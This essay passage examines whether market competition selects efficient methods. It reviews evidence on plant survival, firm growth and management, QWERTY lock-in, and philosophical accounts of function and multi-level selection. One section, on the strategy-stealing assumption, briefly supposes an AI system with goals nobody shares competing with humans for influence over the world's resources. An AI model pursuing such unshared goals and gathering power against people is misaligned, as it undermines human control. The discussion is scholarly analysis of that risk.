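Biologists have faced the same complaint about "the survival of the fittest". Susan Mills and John Beatty gave an influential reply in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). They argued that fitness is a disposition, like solubility. A lump of sugar is soluble because of its chemical structure, even if nobody ever puts it in water. An organism's fitness is likewise the number of offspring it can be expected to leave in its environment, however many it actually leaves. If lightning kills one identical twin and the other has five children, the twins were still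 equally fit. "The fitter type will probably spread" is therefore a prediction that can be false.

The reply works because biologists can often estimate fitness without waiting to see which organisms survive. If a drought leaves only large, hard seeds on an island, a biologist can measure birds' beaks, work out which birds can crack the seeds, and predict that those birds will do better.

An economist can borrow the reply, but a disposition to survive isn't the same thing as low costs. A firm may be likely to last because it makes things cheaply, but also because it hoards cash, has political connections or owns the only quarry in the county, and on the propensity view all of these count equally. Fitness is also relative to surroundings, so a defender can say at most that a surviving method suited the prices, customers and laws of the time. The survivor technique was attractive because it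 let economists skip finding out what makes a firm good, and the reply keeps the theory from being empty by requiring them to find that out.

The steel table allows a rough check of whether size was a lasting advantage. If the changes from 1930 to 1938 showed which sizes were fitter, the same size classes should have gained or lost again from 1938 to 1951. Four of the seven did. The smallest and largest classes lost both times, and two of the middle classes gained both times. The other three reversed direction, so the result is about what one would expect from chance. The earlier period was a depression and the later one included a war, so perhaps conditions changed too much for a fair comparison, but in that case the shares of 1938 were a poor guide to efficiency in 1951.

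### Which factories close

A better test picks a quality that economists can measure in advance and checks whether firms that lack it go on to fail. This tests the third step of the selection argument, that competition shrinks firms that do worse. The obvious quality is productivity, meaning how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, materials and equipment.

Most data on firms record sales in dollars and not in units, so differences in price can look like differences in efficiency. Suppose two bakeries each spend $200 a day. One bakes 120 loaves and sells them for $2.00 each, taking in $240. The other bakes 100 and sells them for $2.60 each, taking in $260, because it is next to the station. The first bakery is 20 percent more efficient measured in loaves, but the second ranks higher measured in dollars.

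Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying simple goods for which the American manufacturing census records physical quantities as well as prices. They used more than 17,000 plant records from the censuses between 1977 and 1997, covering eleven products, including white bread, ready-mixed concrete, ice, gasoline, cardboard boxes and coffee. This let them estimate each plant's physical productivity separately from its demand, meaning how much it could sell at a given price compared with other plants making the same product.

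Plants with high physical productivity tended to charge less, passing some of their advantage on to customers. Plants with high productivity measured in dollars tended to charge more. Earlier researchers had only the dollar figures, so they mixed the separate effects of physical productivity and price on survival and underestimated both.

Physical productivity and demand both mattered for plant survival, but demand mattered much more. A plant one standard deviation above the average in physical productivity was about one percentage point less likely to close before the next census, which is the direction the selection argument requires. For a plant one standard deviation above the average in demand, the figure was about five points. These products are nearly identical from plant to plant, so differences in demand presumably come from location, reputation and long dealings with particular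 buyers. The exact ratio is only a rough guide, because demand here is a residual that includes anything, measured or not, that helps a plant sell. Still, this is the best evidence that competition removes inefficient producers, and in it efficiency in the engineer's sense has less influence on survival than demand.

Studies of firm size support the same conclusion. In *Quantifying the Sources of Firm Heterogeneity* (2016), Colin Hottman, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein used barcode data on American groceries and other consumer goods. They attributed at least four-fifths of the variation in firms' sales to how much customers liked the products and how many products each firm offered, leaving at most a fifth for costs and mark-ups.

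Alchian could have accepted all of this, since his criterion was realized profit and the bakery by the station does make more profit. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes, with Ellul, that the best method wins, because a competitor can copy the station bakery's recipe and ovens exactly and still lose.

### Which firms grow

Selection also works through growth, and in the replicator equation it works only through growth. Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues followed thousands of French and Italian manufacturers in *Corporate Performances and Market Selection* (2010). More productive firms were generally more profitable, but neither productivity nor profitability strongly predicted which firms grew.

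Dosi and three other economists extended the work to France, Germany, Britain and the United States in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015). Productivity accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in growth rates, mostly through recent changes in a firm's productivity rather than its level. A firm that had just improved tended to grow, while one that had been better than its rivals for years had little advantage. The selection argument works only if the level matters, because the better method is supposed to gain ground for as long as it stays better.

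To see how much a fifth is, suppose that productivity and growth both follow a bell curve and that we pick two firms at random. The more productive one will grow faster about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Over many years, even a tendency this weak can transform an industry, provided that the same firms keep the advantage.

Firms mostly don't keep a productivity advantage for long. Chad Syverson's survey of the field, *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), reported that they typically carry 60 to 80 percent of it over to the next year. In the earlier example, firms growing by 10 percent a year started level with rivals growing by 5 percent and had 91 percent of the market after fifty years. If the difference in growth instead shrinks by 30 percent every year, their share levels off at about 54 percent. Winter worried that conditions might change faster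 than selection works, and on these figures they usually do.

The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because errors in the data make advantages look more fleeting than they are, and some advantages do last. But it helps to explain why large gaps in productivity persist. Syverson also reported that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets almost twice as much output from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th.

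There is evidence that selection has weakened in the United States. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that businesses' hiring now responds less to their productivity than it did in the 1980s, although productivity differences between businesses have grown.

### Where selection is strong

Selection is much stronger in some industries. Lucia Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan studied American shops in the 1990s, when large chains were replacing independent stores. They found that nearly all the growth in retail productivity came from more productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. Existing shops hardly improved. This is close to the version of Alchian's model in which firms don't act with a purpose.

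Syverson's study of ready-mixed concrete (2004) helps explain the difference. Wet concrete hardens in the truck, so a plant competes only with others nearby. Where construction is dense and builders have several plants to choose from, the least productive plants are missing and average productivity is higher. Where construction is sparse, unproductive plants survive because their competitors are too far away.

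Steel is another case, and it shows a limit of Stigler's table. From the 1960s onwards, companies built "minimills", which melt scrap in electric furnaces and can be profitable at a much smaller scale than the old mills that start from iron ore. Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker traced the industry's productivity from 1963 to 2002 and found that about a third of the improvement came from minimills displacing the older technology, a clear case of selection among methods. Competition from the minimills also drove the surviving older mills to improve. A survivor test in 1951 could not have revealed any of this, because minimills weren't yet in the market.

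The threat of selection can sometimes make firms more efficient even when few of them fail. James Schmitz (2005) studied the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes, which had faced no foreign competition in their home market for nearly a century. In the early 1980s Brazilian producers began offering ore in Chicago at much lower prices. Output per worker, which had barely changed in the previous decade, doubled within a few years, mostly because mines gave up rules about who could do which job. The better working practices had been available all along. This fits Nelson and Winter's firms, which search for better methods only when their returns fall below what they will accept. It also means that a method's long survival in a sheltered industry is hardly evidence that it is efficient.

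### Badly managed firms that last

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen tried to measure management directly in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007). Their interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the firm tracked production and dealt with poor performers, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know about the scoring, and the interviewers didn't know how the firms were doing financially.

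Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, so selection does favor better management. But every country had a long tail of very badly managed firms that were still in business. Such firms were more common where competition was weak and where a family had handed the business down to the eldest son. An heir who doesn't want to sell and doesn't insist on a normal return can keep a badly managed firm going for decades by, in Friedman's terms, putting in resources from outside.

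Firms might be well run because they can afford better management. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reports an experiment in which Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to a randomly chosen group of textile plants near Mumbai and compared them with similar plants that got much less. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The advice was mostly ordinary, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording defects and labeling the yarn in the storeroom, which raises the question of why firms in a crowded industry had not done these things already.

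Many owners had never heard of the practices, or didn't believe they would be profitable. Competition did not force owners to adopt them, because tariffs kept out foreign cloth and good local firms didn't expand enough to take over the market. Owners rarely trusted anyone outside the family to run a plant, so the number of plants a firm had depended more on how many male relatives the owner had than on how well he managed. A mediocre firm could therefore outgrow an excellent one if its owner had more sons. The selection criterion here is something like the supply of trusted sons, which is not a measure of efficiency.

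The team went back eight or nine years later. The plants that had received the advice were still ahead of the others, but they had dropped about half of the practices, often after a change of manager. Good practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms, which counts against Alchian's idea that imitation would play the role of heredity, at least in this industry.

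### Lock-in

Even under strong competition, early luck may make a competitor so hard to beat that it survives for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the keyboard as an example. The designers of the first commercial typewriters in the 1870s settled on the QWERTY layout partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout because most machines had it, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep building it. By the time jamming no longer mattered, changing the layout meant retraining typists. Almost nobody switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak and William Dealey patented in 1936, although David cited U.S. Navy tests in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

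Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found that the Navy's tests compared dissimilar groups of typists, and that the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war was Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak. In a 1956 test for the American government, Earle Strong had experienced typists retrain on Dvorak's layout. They needed about a month to regain their old speed, and then improved less than a group that spent the time practising on QWERTY. Later ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at a few percent. QWERTY had also beaten many other layouts in the 1880s and 1890s, when typewriter makers competed hard and held public speed contests.

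The facts strongly favor Liebowitz and Margolis in this dispute. But a keyboard that is only a few percent faster can still be worth learning. A typist who lost twenty working days to retraining and then worked 5 percent faster would recover the lost time after 400 working days, less than two years, provided that every later employer had a Dvorak machine. QWERTY's survival therefore shows that no rival was better by more than the cost of switching to it, which is high only because QWERTY was adopted first.

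Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how this can happen in general. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. 55 percent prefer A and 45 percent prefer B, and each buyer values her favourite at $45 more than the other. But each existing user of a technology also adds $10 to its value, through spare parts, trained staff or people to exchange files with. Once either technology is five users ahead, its lead is worth $50, so every later buyer chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer the other.

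The lead goes up by one when an A-lover arrives and down by one when a B-lover arrives, like the winnings in a coin game with a slightly bent coin. The chance that B gets five ahead first is

1 / (1 + (0.55/0.45)⁵) ≈ 0.27

The less popular technology therefore takes the whole market about one time in four, usually within the first few dozen buyers. If the preference were worth $95, so that a technology needed a lead of ten to win, the chance would fall to about 12 percent. An economist who knew every buyer's tastes but not their order of arrival couldn't predict which technology would win.

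When B wins in this example, 55 percent of buyers lose $45 and 45 percent gain $45, a small average loss of $4.50 per buyer. Arthur gave a worse case, in which A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each further user, while B is worth 4 to its first user but gains 0.3. The first buyer takes A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so every later buyer takes A too. After a hundred buyers A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it.

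Liebowitz and Margolis answered that someone could profit by preventing this. If a company owned B, it could pay the first buyers to choose B. In Arthur's example, the subsidy would be 6 for the first buyer, 5.7 for the second, and so on, reaching zero at the twenty-first, when B is worth as much as an A that nobody has bought. The subsidies would total 63. The first hundred buyers are together 390 better off with B than with A, so the company could easily earn the subsidies back. Liebowitz and Margolis thought an outcome was worth calling a market failure only if someone could have foreseen it and profitably corrected it at the time, and they doubted that anyone had documented a clear case.

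Their argument depends on an owner who can foresee how good B will become. Arthur's buyers can't, and Alchian's theory assumes that firms can't either. An investor who could predict which unpopular technology would be worth 34 after a hundred sales would not need selection to find it.

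## In what sense a selection process has an end

Competition sorts firms by profit in some industries, though often weakly. According to the selection argument, if profit decides which methods last, then profit is what the methods are for. Whether this follows depends on what one means by an end, and an invented business can illustrate the possible meanings.

Ruth owns a chain of bakeries that close on Sundays, because she believes that God commanded a day of rest. Her rivals open all week. Opening on Sundays would add $20,000 a year to each shop's profit from sales. But bakers without a fixed day off tend to quit, so a rival shop replaces seven of its ten staff every year, while each of Ruth's shops replaces two. Each replacement costs $6,000, so she saves $30,000 a shop. Each of her shops therefore makes $60,000 a year, while a similar rival shop makes $50,000. If a new shop costs $500,000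 and everyone puts all their profits into new shops, her chain grows by 12 percent a year and the rivals by 10. If she and her rivals start with the same number of shops, she owns about 71 percent of them after fifty years.

Nobody in the town has done this calculation. The rivals can see their Sunday takings, but neither they nor Ruth have connected the rivals' staff resignations with their opening hours.

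The selection criterion here is profit reinvested in new shops, since it decides whose methods spread. On some philosophers' accounts, the function of closing on Sundays is to keep staff. Ruth's aim in closing is to obey God. Whether the town is better off with bakeries that close on Sundays is a question of value, and people who want fresh bread that day may answer it differently from the bakers.

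### A criterion alone

A process can sort things by a criterion without having an end. A slowing river drops its gravel first and its sand further down, so where a grain settles depends on its weight. But nobody thinks that the sand has done well, or that the river's purpose is to select for lightness. If a criterion were enough to give a process an end, every sieve and every landslide would have one.

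The bakeries differ from the river because Ruth copies her methods from shop to shop, while a grain of sand that travels far doesn't produce more grains like itself. The profit from one shop pays for another with the same opening hours, so the new shop has those hours partly because of their effect in the old one. Several philosophers think this kind of history is enough to give a habit a purpose.

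### Kept for an effect

In a 1973 article, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood, not because they make a thumping noise, so circulation is the function and the noise is a side effect. In *Functions*, an essay for the article's twentieth anniversary, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright with reorienting the debate.

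*Teleological Notions in Biology* lists the standard complaints about talk of purpose in nature, among them that it makes future results cause present traits and that it attributes minds to things that have none. Explaining purpose by selection offers a way around both. Last year's savings on staff paid for this year's shop, so the cause comes before the effect, and nobody needs to have foreseen the savings. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* discusses an objection from Robert Cummins, who held that a thing's function explains its presence only when somebody made it for that function. Natural selection is the obvious candidate to replace the maker's intention in explaining why the thing is there.

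Wright's formula counts too many things as functions, however. Christopher Boorse imagined a leak in a gas hose that knocks out anyone who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, so on Wright's account that would be its function. Faults in a business can persist in the same way. A complaints line that loses messages may survive for years because complaints about the line are lost too.

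Ruth Millikan's account, from the 1980s, excludes such cases by requiring copies. Roughly, a thing has, in her terms, the "proper function" of doing something if it is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because they did it. The leak is not a copy of anything earlier, so it has no proper function.

Millikan's account has some odd consequences for the bakeries. In the first shop, Sunday closing had no function, because Ruth simply started it. In the twentieth, it has the function of keeping staff, because the staff who stayed in the other nineteen helped to pay for that shop. The habit acquired a purpose without anyone changing their mind. If Ruth opens a shop in a town where work is so scarce that no baker would ever quit, Sunday closing there costs $20,000 a year and saves nothing. On Millikan's account, it still has the function of keeping staff but fails to perform it.

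This possibility of failure is the fifth step's greatest strength. A function sets a standard that a method can meet or miss, and nobody had to choose it. But the standard belongs to the habit, not to the baking industry, and not every useful habit has a function. In a common version of the theory, which David Buller sets out, a trait has a function only if selection once favoured it over alternatives because of its effect. If a law had always closed every bakery on Sundays, selection would never have favoured closing over an alternative, so closing would have no function, however many bakers it kept. Buller prefers a weaker version that doesn't require alternatives, only that the trait's effects helped its bearers to leave copies.

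### Whether anyone has shown the loop

The story about Ruth stipulates its mechanism, but real social explanations often leave the mechanism out. The social theorist Jon Elster complained that sociologists and Marxists would find that some practice benefits a group, and then treat the benefit as the reason the practice exists. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he set out what such an explanation needs. The practice must have an effect that benefits the group, and the people involved must neither intend the effect nor recognize it. The effect must also keep the practice going through a feedback loop that passes through the group. Elster thought most writers just assumed that this loop existed.

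He accepted that natural selection among firms could in principle supply one. To show that it does so for Ruth's chain, somebody would have to establish that staff stay because of the free Sundays, that the savings paid for the new shops, and that the new shops kept the same hours. If the money for expansion came from a relative, Sunday closing would still help to keep staff, but that benefit would not explain why so many bakeries close on Sundays. The condition about recognition also matters. If Ruth reads her accounts and starts closing on Sundays to reduce staff turnover, her intention explains the practice, and selection explains less of it.

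Philip Pettit replied that a functional explanation may show why a pattern of behaviour is robust, rather than why it arose or persisted. He draws this distinction in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2001), and in 1996 he had called the underlying idea virtual selection. Suppose that no Sunday-closing bakery ever outgrew a rival. It could still be true that if Ruth's managers started opening on Sundays, bakers would resign, profits would fall and the managers would go back to closing. The effect on staff would then protect the practice even though it had not produced it.

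This account fairly explains one thing people want to know about a custom, and it answers the charge that an explanation without a selection history is empty. But it relies on a claim about what would happen, which can be just as hard to establish. In the example, the pressure that would bring back Sunday closing looks weak. Rivals have failed to notice a difference of $10,000 a shop for years, so there is no reason to expect Ruth's managers to notice it either. If they didn't, the chain would return to closing only as the Sunday-opening branches slowly lost ground to the others. And while Ruth is in charge, her faith would keep the shops closed even if every baker in town wanted to work on Sundays.

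### Which effect did the work

Every shop in Ruth's chain has a green awning, so green awnings have spread through the town as fast as Sunday closing, but they didn't help the chain grow. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) uses a child's toy to illustrate the difference between a trait that spreads and a trait that causes the spread. The toy is a cylinder with perforated shelves inside. The holes get smaller towards the bottom, so only the smallest balls get all the way down when a child shakes it. Those balls all happen to be green, but the toy would sort them the same way if they were painted another color. Sober says there is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* small ones, because their size got them there.

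Jerry Fodor argued, most fully in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, that when two traits always occur together, nothing in natural selection determines which one was selected for. Polar bears are white and match their surroundings, and in the Arctic every bear that benefited from one benefited from the other. The claim that selection favoured the match and not the whiteness is therefore a claim about what would have happened to white bears somewhere green. A breeder can select for one of two such traits because people can represent cases that never occurred, but natural selection has no mind and so cannot. Fodor also denied that there are general laws of selection that could settle the matter.

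Sober, Ned Block and Philip Kitcher all answered that the distinction is about causes, which can differ without a mind to tell them apart, as they do in the toy. Suppose Ruth also leads prayers in every shop at five each morning, so that every bakery in town with free Sundays also has prayers, and vice versa. Nobody could tell from the growth rates which one kept the bakers. But one of them did, or both, and Ruth could find out by dropping the prayers in a few shops. If she never tries, nobody may ever know, but there would still be a fact about what kept the bakers. The critics seem clearly right on this point.

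A harder version of Fodor's worry remains. Sunday closing has a chain of effects. Rested bakers stay, so Ruth hires less often, which lowers her costs and raises her profit, so she opens more shops. No experiment can show which of these effects selection favoured, because each one leads to the next. Karen Neander raised the same problem with an antelope whose altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets it live on higher ground, which helps it survive and breed. She preferred to give the function as the effect closest to the trait, so the haemoglobin is for taking up oxygen. Others choose differently, and for most purposes in biology the choice hardly matters.

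Which method is most efficient depends on which link in the chain one takes as the end. If Sunday closing is for giving bakers rest, the obvious rival method is a shorter working day. If it is for keeping bakers, a pay rise might do better. If it is for cutting the cost of hiring, a machine that kneads and shapes the dough would beat both, since it would leave fewer bakers to replace. If it is for profit, any profitable change is a rival, including giving up bread to sell phones. Selection produced the whole chain and doesn't mark any link as the end, so anyone who calls one of these methods the most efficient has to choose a link first.

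### What it is that multiplies

So far the thing that spreads has been a chain of shops. Other things spread too, and each has its own criterion.

| What multiplies | How it multiplies | What decides its success |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Ruth opens new shops | Profit that she reinvests |
| The routine of closing on Sundays | Other owners copy it | How visible and easy to copy it is |
| The manager | Head office promotes her and she trains others | What head office notices |
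| The product, say a rye loaf that keeps for two days | Customers reorder it | What people want on a Saturday |

Selection at different levels can favor different things. A manager who hides her shop's losses may be promoted while the firm declines, and a rye loaf can benefit from Sunday closing even as the chain that sells it goes bankrupt.

Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* gives a numerical example of selection acting on several levels at once. Staff meet in pairs and either cooperate or compete, for instance by sabotaging each other's work. Two cooperators earn 10 each. A saboteur who meets a cooperator earns 15, and the cooperator earns nothing. Two saboteurs earn 5 each. In a firm of 20 cooperators, everyone earns 10 and the total is 200. In a firm of 15 cooperators and 5 saboteurs, the cooperators average 7.5, the saboteurs average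 12.5, and the total is 175. The saboteurs earn more than the cooperators in their firm, but their firm earns less than the one with only cooperators.

Whether selection between firms or selection within them prevails depends on how cooperators and saboteurs are distributed among the firms. Suppose that each type's numbers next year are proportional to what it earned this year. The firm without saboteurs grows from 50 to about 53 percent of all staff, but saboteurs rise from 25 to 36 percent of the mixed firm, and cooperators fall from 87.5 to about 83 percent of the two firms' combined staff. If one firm had been all cooperators and the other all saboteurs, the cooperators' overall share would have risen from 50 to 67 percent. Fresh Economic Thinking concludes that strong competition between firms can weed out the ones that fight internally, and that weak competition lets the fighting spread.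 In the mixed case, selection between firms rewards cooperation while selection within the mixed firm rewards sabotage, and neither is the more basic answer to what selection rewards.

A trait can also spread while the person who started it is losing the evolutionary game. *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, gives the example of the colour purple. If someone's efforts make purple more popular, but purple does nothing to spread the rest of what that person stands for, and those other things are declining, the person is probably losing, and purple will fade in its turn. Similarly, every bakery in Ruth's county might come to close on Sundays because the owners' association recommends it for staff morale, while her church shuts down for lack of members.

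### How profit becomes somebody's aim

Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar once helped their ancestors survive and have children. People who eat a doughnut want the doughnut and need not want descendants, as the use of contraception shows. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. An animal carries out the behaviours that worked in the past, and fitness, the criterion of selection, need not be among its goals. Similarly, Ruth's bakeries are profitable because of a habit that she does not connect with profit.

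But far more people in companies want profit than one would expect if competition didn't affect their aims. Karl Marx offered an explanation in *Capital* (1867), where he wrote that competition confronts each capitalist with "external coercive laws". A factory owner has to keep enlarging his capital merely to preserve it, because his rivals are enlarging theirs, and whether he is kind or greedy makes little difference. This pressure differs from selection in Alchian's bare sense because it works on people who are still in business and can see what happened to those who aren't. They change before they fail, as the Great Lakes iron ore mines did when Brazilian ore arrived.

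How much selection forces on anyone depends on how tight the competition is. Ruth makes $10,000 a year more per shop than her rivals, so she could give all of that to her church and still keep up with them. If a supermarket arrives and margins fall to nothing, she can give nothing away, and if Sunday closing then costs more than it saves, she will have to give up either Sunday closing or her shops. Even then, profit need not become what she ultimately wants. Marx's argument explains why she would have to pursue it, but she may do so to keep a business that gives its bakers Sundays off.

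Max Weber wrote in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* that capitalism "educates and selects the economic subjects which it needs". Manufacturers who go against its norms go out of business, and workers who can't adapt to them lose their jobs. Schools and apprenticeships train the next generation to fit these norms. Over time, owners who treat profit as a means retire and are replaced by people who have always seen it as an end.

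Weber saw that this explains less than it seems to, because a way of life had to exist among whole groups, not just a few scattered individuals, before capitalism could select it. He looked for its source in the Calvinist idea that steady work and thrift were a calling. So in his account the habits that the market later rewarded began much as Ruth's did, with people trying to please God. Later generations kept the habits without the religious reason for them. "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so," he wrote. Historians have disputed his account of Calvinism ever since, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Selection can spread an aim, but it can also preserve a behaviour while the aim behind it changes, and a record of which behaviours survived is consistent with either.

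### Copying whatever wins

If profit is only a condition of surviving competition, people with other aims could meet that condition too. Several writers on the distant future have argued from this that competition need not change aims at all.

In a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman imagined two civilizations that start spreading through an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Although the Locusts spend nothing on happiness, the Eudaimonians can nearly match their speed by expanding just as greedily and putting off happiness until the race is over. Both would send out probes that build copies of themselves, and the instruction "later, make people happy" would add almost nothing to the vast stores of data each probe already carries.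 Shulman guessed that it might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the delays that chance would cause.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalized the point in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argued that anyone who cares about the future, whatever they want from it, has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves now, so selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Suppose two bakery owners start with equal capital and their businesses each return 10 percent a year. If one gives 3 percent of her capital to the poor every year and the other reinvests everything, the second will be about four times as rich after fifty years. His wealth grows at the same rate whether he is a miser or plans to leave it all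 to the poor, so market selection favours both aims equally until he dies.

For AI, the idea became the "strategy-stealing assumption", a name from game theory. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagines that an AI system with goals nobody shares controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups that can each gather influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry every group and the AI should end up with about 1 percent. The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, assumes that for any strategy the AI might use, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent one.

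Whether the argument applies to someone depends mainly on whether their aim can be postponed. It works for people who care only about how things end up. But Ruth believes that she must not trade on Sundays, and she could not obey that rule by trading on Sundays for fifty years and then stopping. Nor can people postpone their aim if they want to feed those who are hungry this winter, or if they mind the harm that expansion does along the way. A commenter on Shulman's post pointed out that if the probes themselves could suffer, the expansion might do a great deal of harm before it produced any of the happiness. People with such aims can't copy the winning strategy, because they object to copying it.

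It also helps if the competition ends. Shulman relied on the expansion of the universe, which puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. He accepted that in an endless space even a tiny disadvantage for the Eudaimonians would eventually let the Locusts surround them and take nearly everything. Markets have no such limit. When a patient philanthropist finally starts spending, his wealth starts to shrink relative to that of people who are still reinvesting, and if he waits until nobody can threaten him, he may never spend.

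Another question is who can hold an aim steady for so long. Shulman thought that digital systems could, since they can check their copies against one another and correct mistakes. Christiano admitted that the historical record is poor. He thought evolution had to give animals drives that lead to multiplying because they don't plan backwards from distant goals. Organizations that value growth for its own sake grow more easily than those that have to keep reminding themselves what the growth is for. And a foundation can expand only by hiring, so its values drift towards those of the people available to hire. This is the retention step again, applied to aims instead of methods, and it mostly fails in human institutions. Christiano expected machines to be better at it, because their makers could set the next generation's values directly. He may be right, but one reply to his essay was that machines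 with such stable values might not be efficient enough to survive against messier ones.

Even where all of this holds, the patient people who come to dominate may not have good values. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) adds fanatics to Christiano's picture and models the result with the replicator equation. Patient people with decent values start as 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Patient fanatics start as 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The decent group's share climbs to just over 20 percent, then falls as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford doesn't think one group would always spread faster, and concludes only that nobody should be confident about which would win.

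Strategies may also be harder to copy for some aims than for others. Wei Dai, in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, objected that people make many mistakes that an ideal planner would not, and can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Owners can check a manager's sales every month, but a manager whose job is to improve customers' lives could fool them, and perhaps herself, for years about how well she is doing. Joe Carlsmith, in his talk *Can goodness compete?*, worries that for reasons like these the values people care about most could lose to locust-like ones, even if engineers learned to build AI systems that do what their owners want.

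The copying argument therefore works well against the claim that competition must make profit everyone's real aim. It offers no reassurance to people whose aims govern how they act today. On either reading, it counts against the fifth step, because if people with opposite aims can win by the same method, winning can't be the purpose for which all of them use it.

### Why survival is not a reason

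Drug resistance in the malaria parasite has a function on any of the accounts above. Resistant parasites survived treatment and multiplied, and their descendants carry the trait because it protected their ancestors from the drug. The trait works extremely well, but nobody has a reason to want more of it. A function gives a standard for judging whether a thing does its job, but whether anyone should want the job done is a separate question.

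People often move from the claim that evolution has a direction to the claim that the direction is good. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues against the idea that evolution tends towards ever more worthwhile forms of life, and describes futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. Christiano, despite his optimism, thought it possible that almost all resources could go to automation that experiences nothing, since no law of nature makes productive things happy. Another reader of his essay remarked that it is a big jump from saying that evolution has a direction to saying that it is the direction we want.

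Defenders of markets have a better reply than defenders of evolution do. They say that a bakery survives because people buy its bread, so its survival is evidence that it gives people something they want. That is often true, but the reason to value the bakery is then that people like the bread. Survival adds no value beyond that of the criterion for selection. A baker can also survive by burning down his rivals' shops, and a family can survive in the trade by keeping its recipe secret until everyone else has forgotten how to make rye bread.

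What selection favours can still matter as a fact. Someone who wants a custom to last has to care whether it covers its costs, and anyone may prefer a method with a long record to an untried one. Hanson thinks most people misjudge which of their habits selection favours, but he allows that they might reasonably not care much about winning and settle for living by the values they have. If wages rose, or a new kind of oven made bakers easy to replace, Ruth's Sundays might start to cost her $20,000 a shop and save her nothing. She would then know what keeping them costs, but would still have to decide whether to keep them.

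## Who sets the terms on which methods survive

Ruth's free Sundays pay for themselves only while bakers are hard to replace, which depends partly on laws about pay, hours and who may work. The fourth step of the selection argument is that the criterion works whatever the participants want. This is true for Ruth because she can't change the going wage, but her country's voters and legislators are also participants, and they can change it.

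### How a wage law picks a method

Suppose bakeries can make a batch of bread in two ways. Method A takes 4 hours of labour and $10 of machine costs, and method B takes 1 hour and $30. If the hourly wage is w dollars, then

cost of A = 4w + 10

cost of B = w + 30

A and B cost the same when 3w = 20, which is a wage (w) of about $6.67. At a wage of $5, A costs $30 and B costs $35. At $8, A costs $42 and B costs $38.

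Suppose the wage is $5, competition has pushed the price of a batch down to $30, and nearly every bakery uses method A, which takes more labor than method B. The legislature then sets a minimum wage of $8. Once the price settles at $38, bakeries that stay with A lose $4 a batch, and those that use B take over, even though nobody has built a better oven. The legislature has changed which bakeries survive, just as the petrol companies changed which of Alchian's travellers could keep going when they moved their supplies to another road.

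Laws that don't mention wages can have the same effect. At a wage of $6, A costs $34 and B costs $36. If a tax break cuts the cost of machines by a fifth, A costs $32 and B costs $30.

An economist might reply that A is still the efficient method and that the minimum wage only obscures this. If bakers' next best jobs would produce $5 worth of goods an hour, a batch made by method B uses up $35 worth of resources, whatever the legal minimum. This is a good argument where many employers compete for the same workers. But the $5 also depends on laws. The number of people looking for work at that wage depends on whether children may take jobs, how long the working day may be, who may enter the country, and what people can live on if they turn a job down. A change in any of these could push the wage past $6.67 without any law about wages. The economist can compare the minimum wage with the prices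 that the other laws produce, but not with prices unaffected by law, because there are none.

### Markets and the laws behind them

Vanberg (1986) wrote in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* that "there is no such thing as a 'market as such.'" People always trade under some set of rules, enforced by private sanctions or by a state. He directed this at both economists who look for market failures and those who praise an unhampered market.

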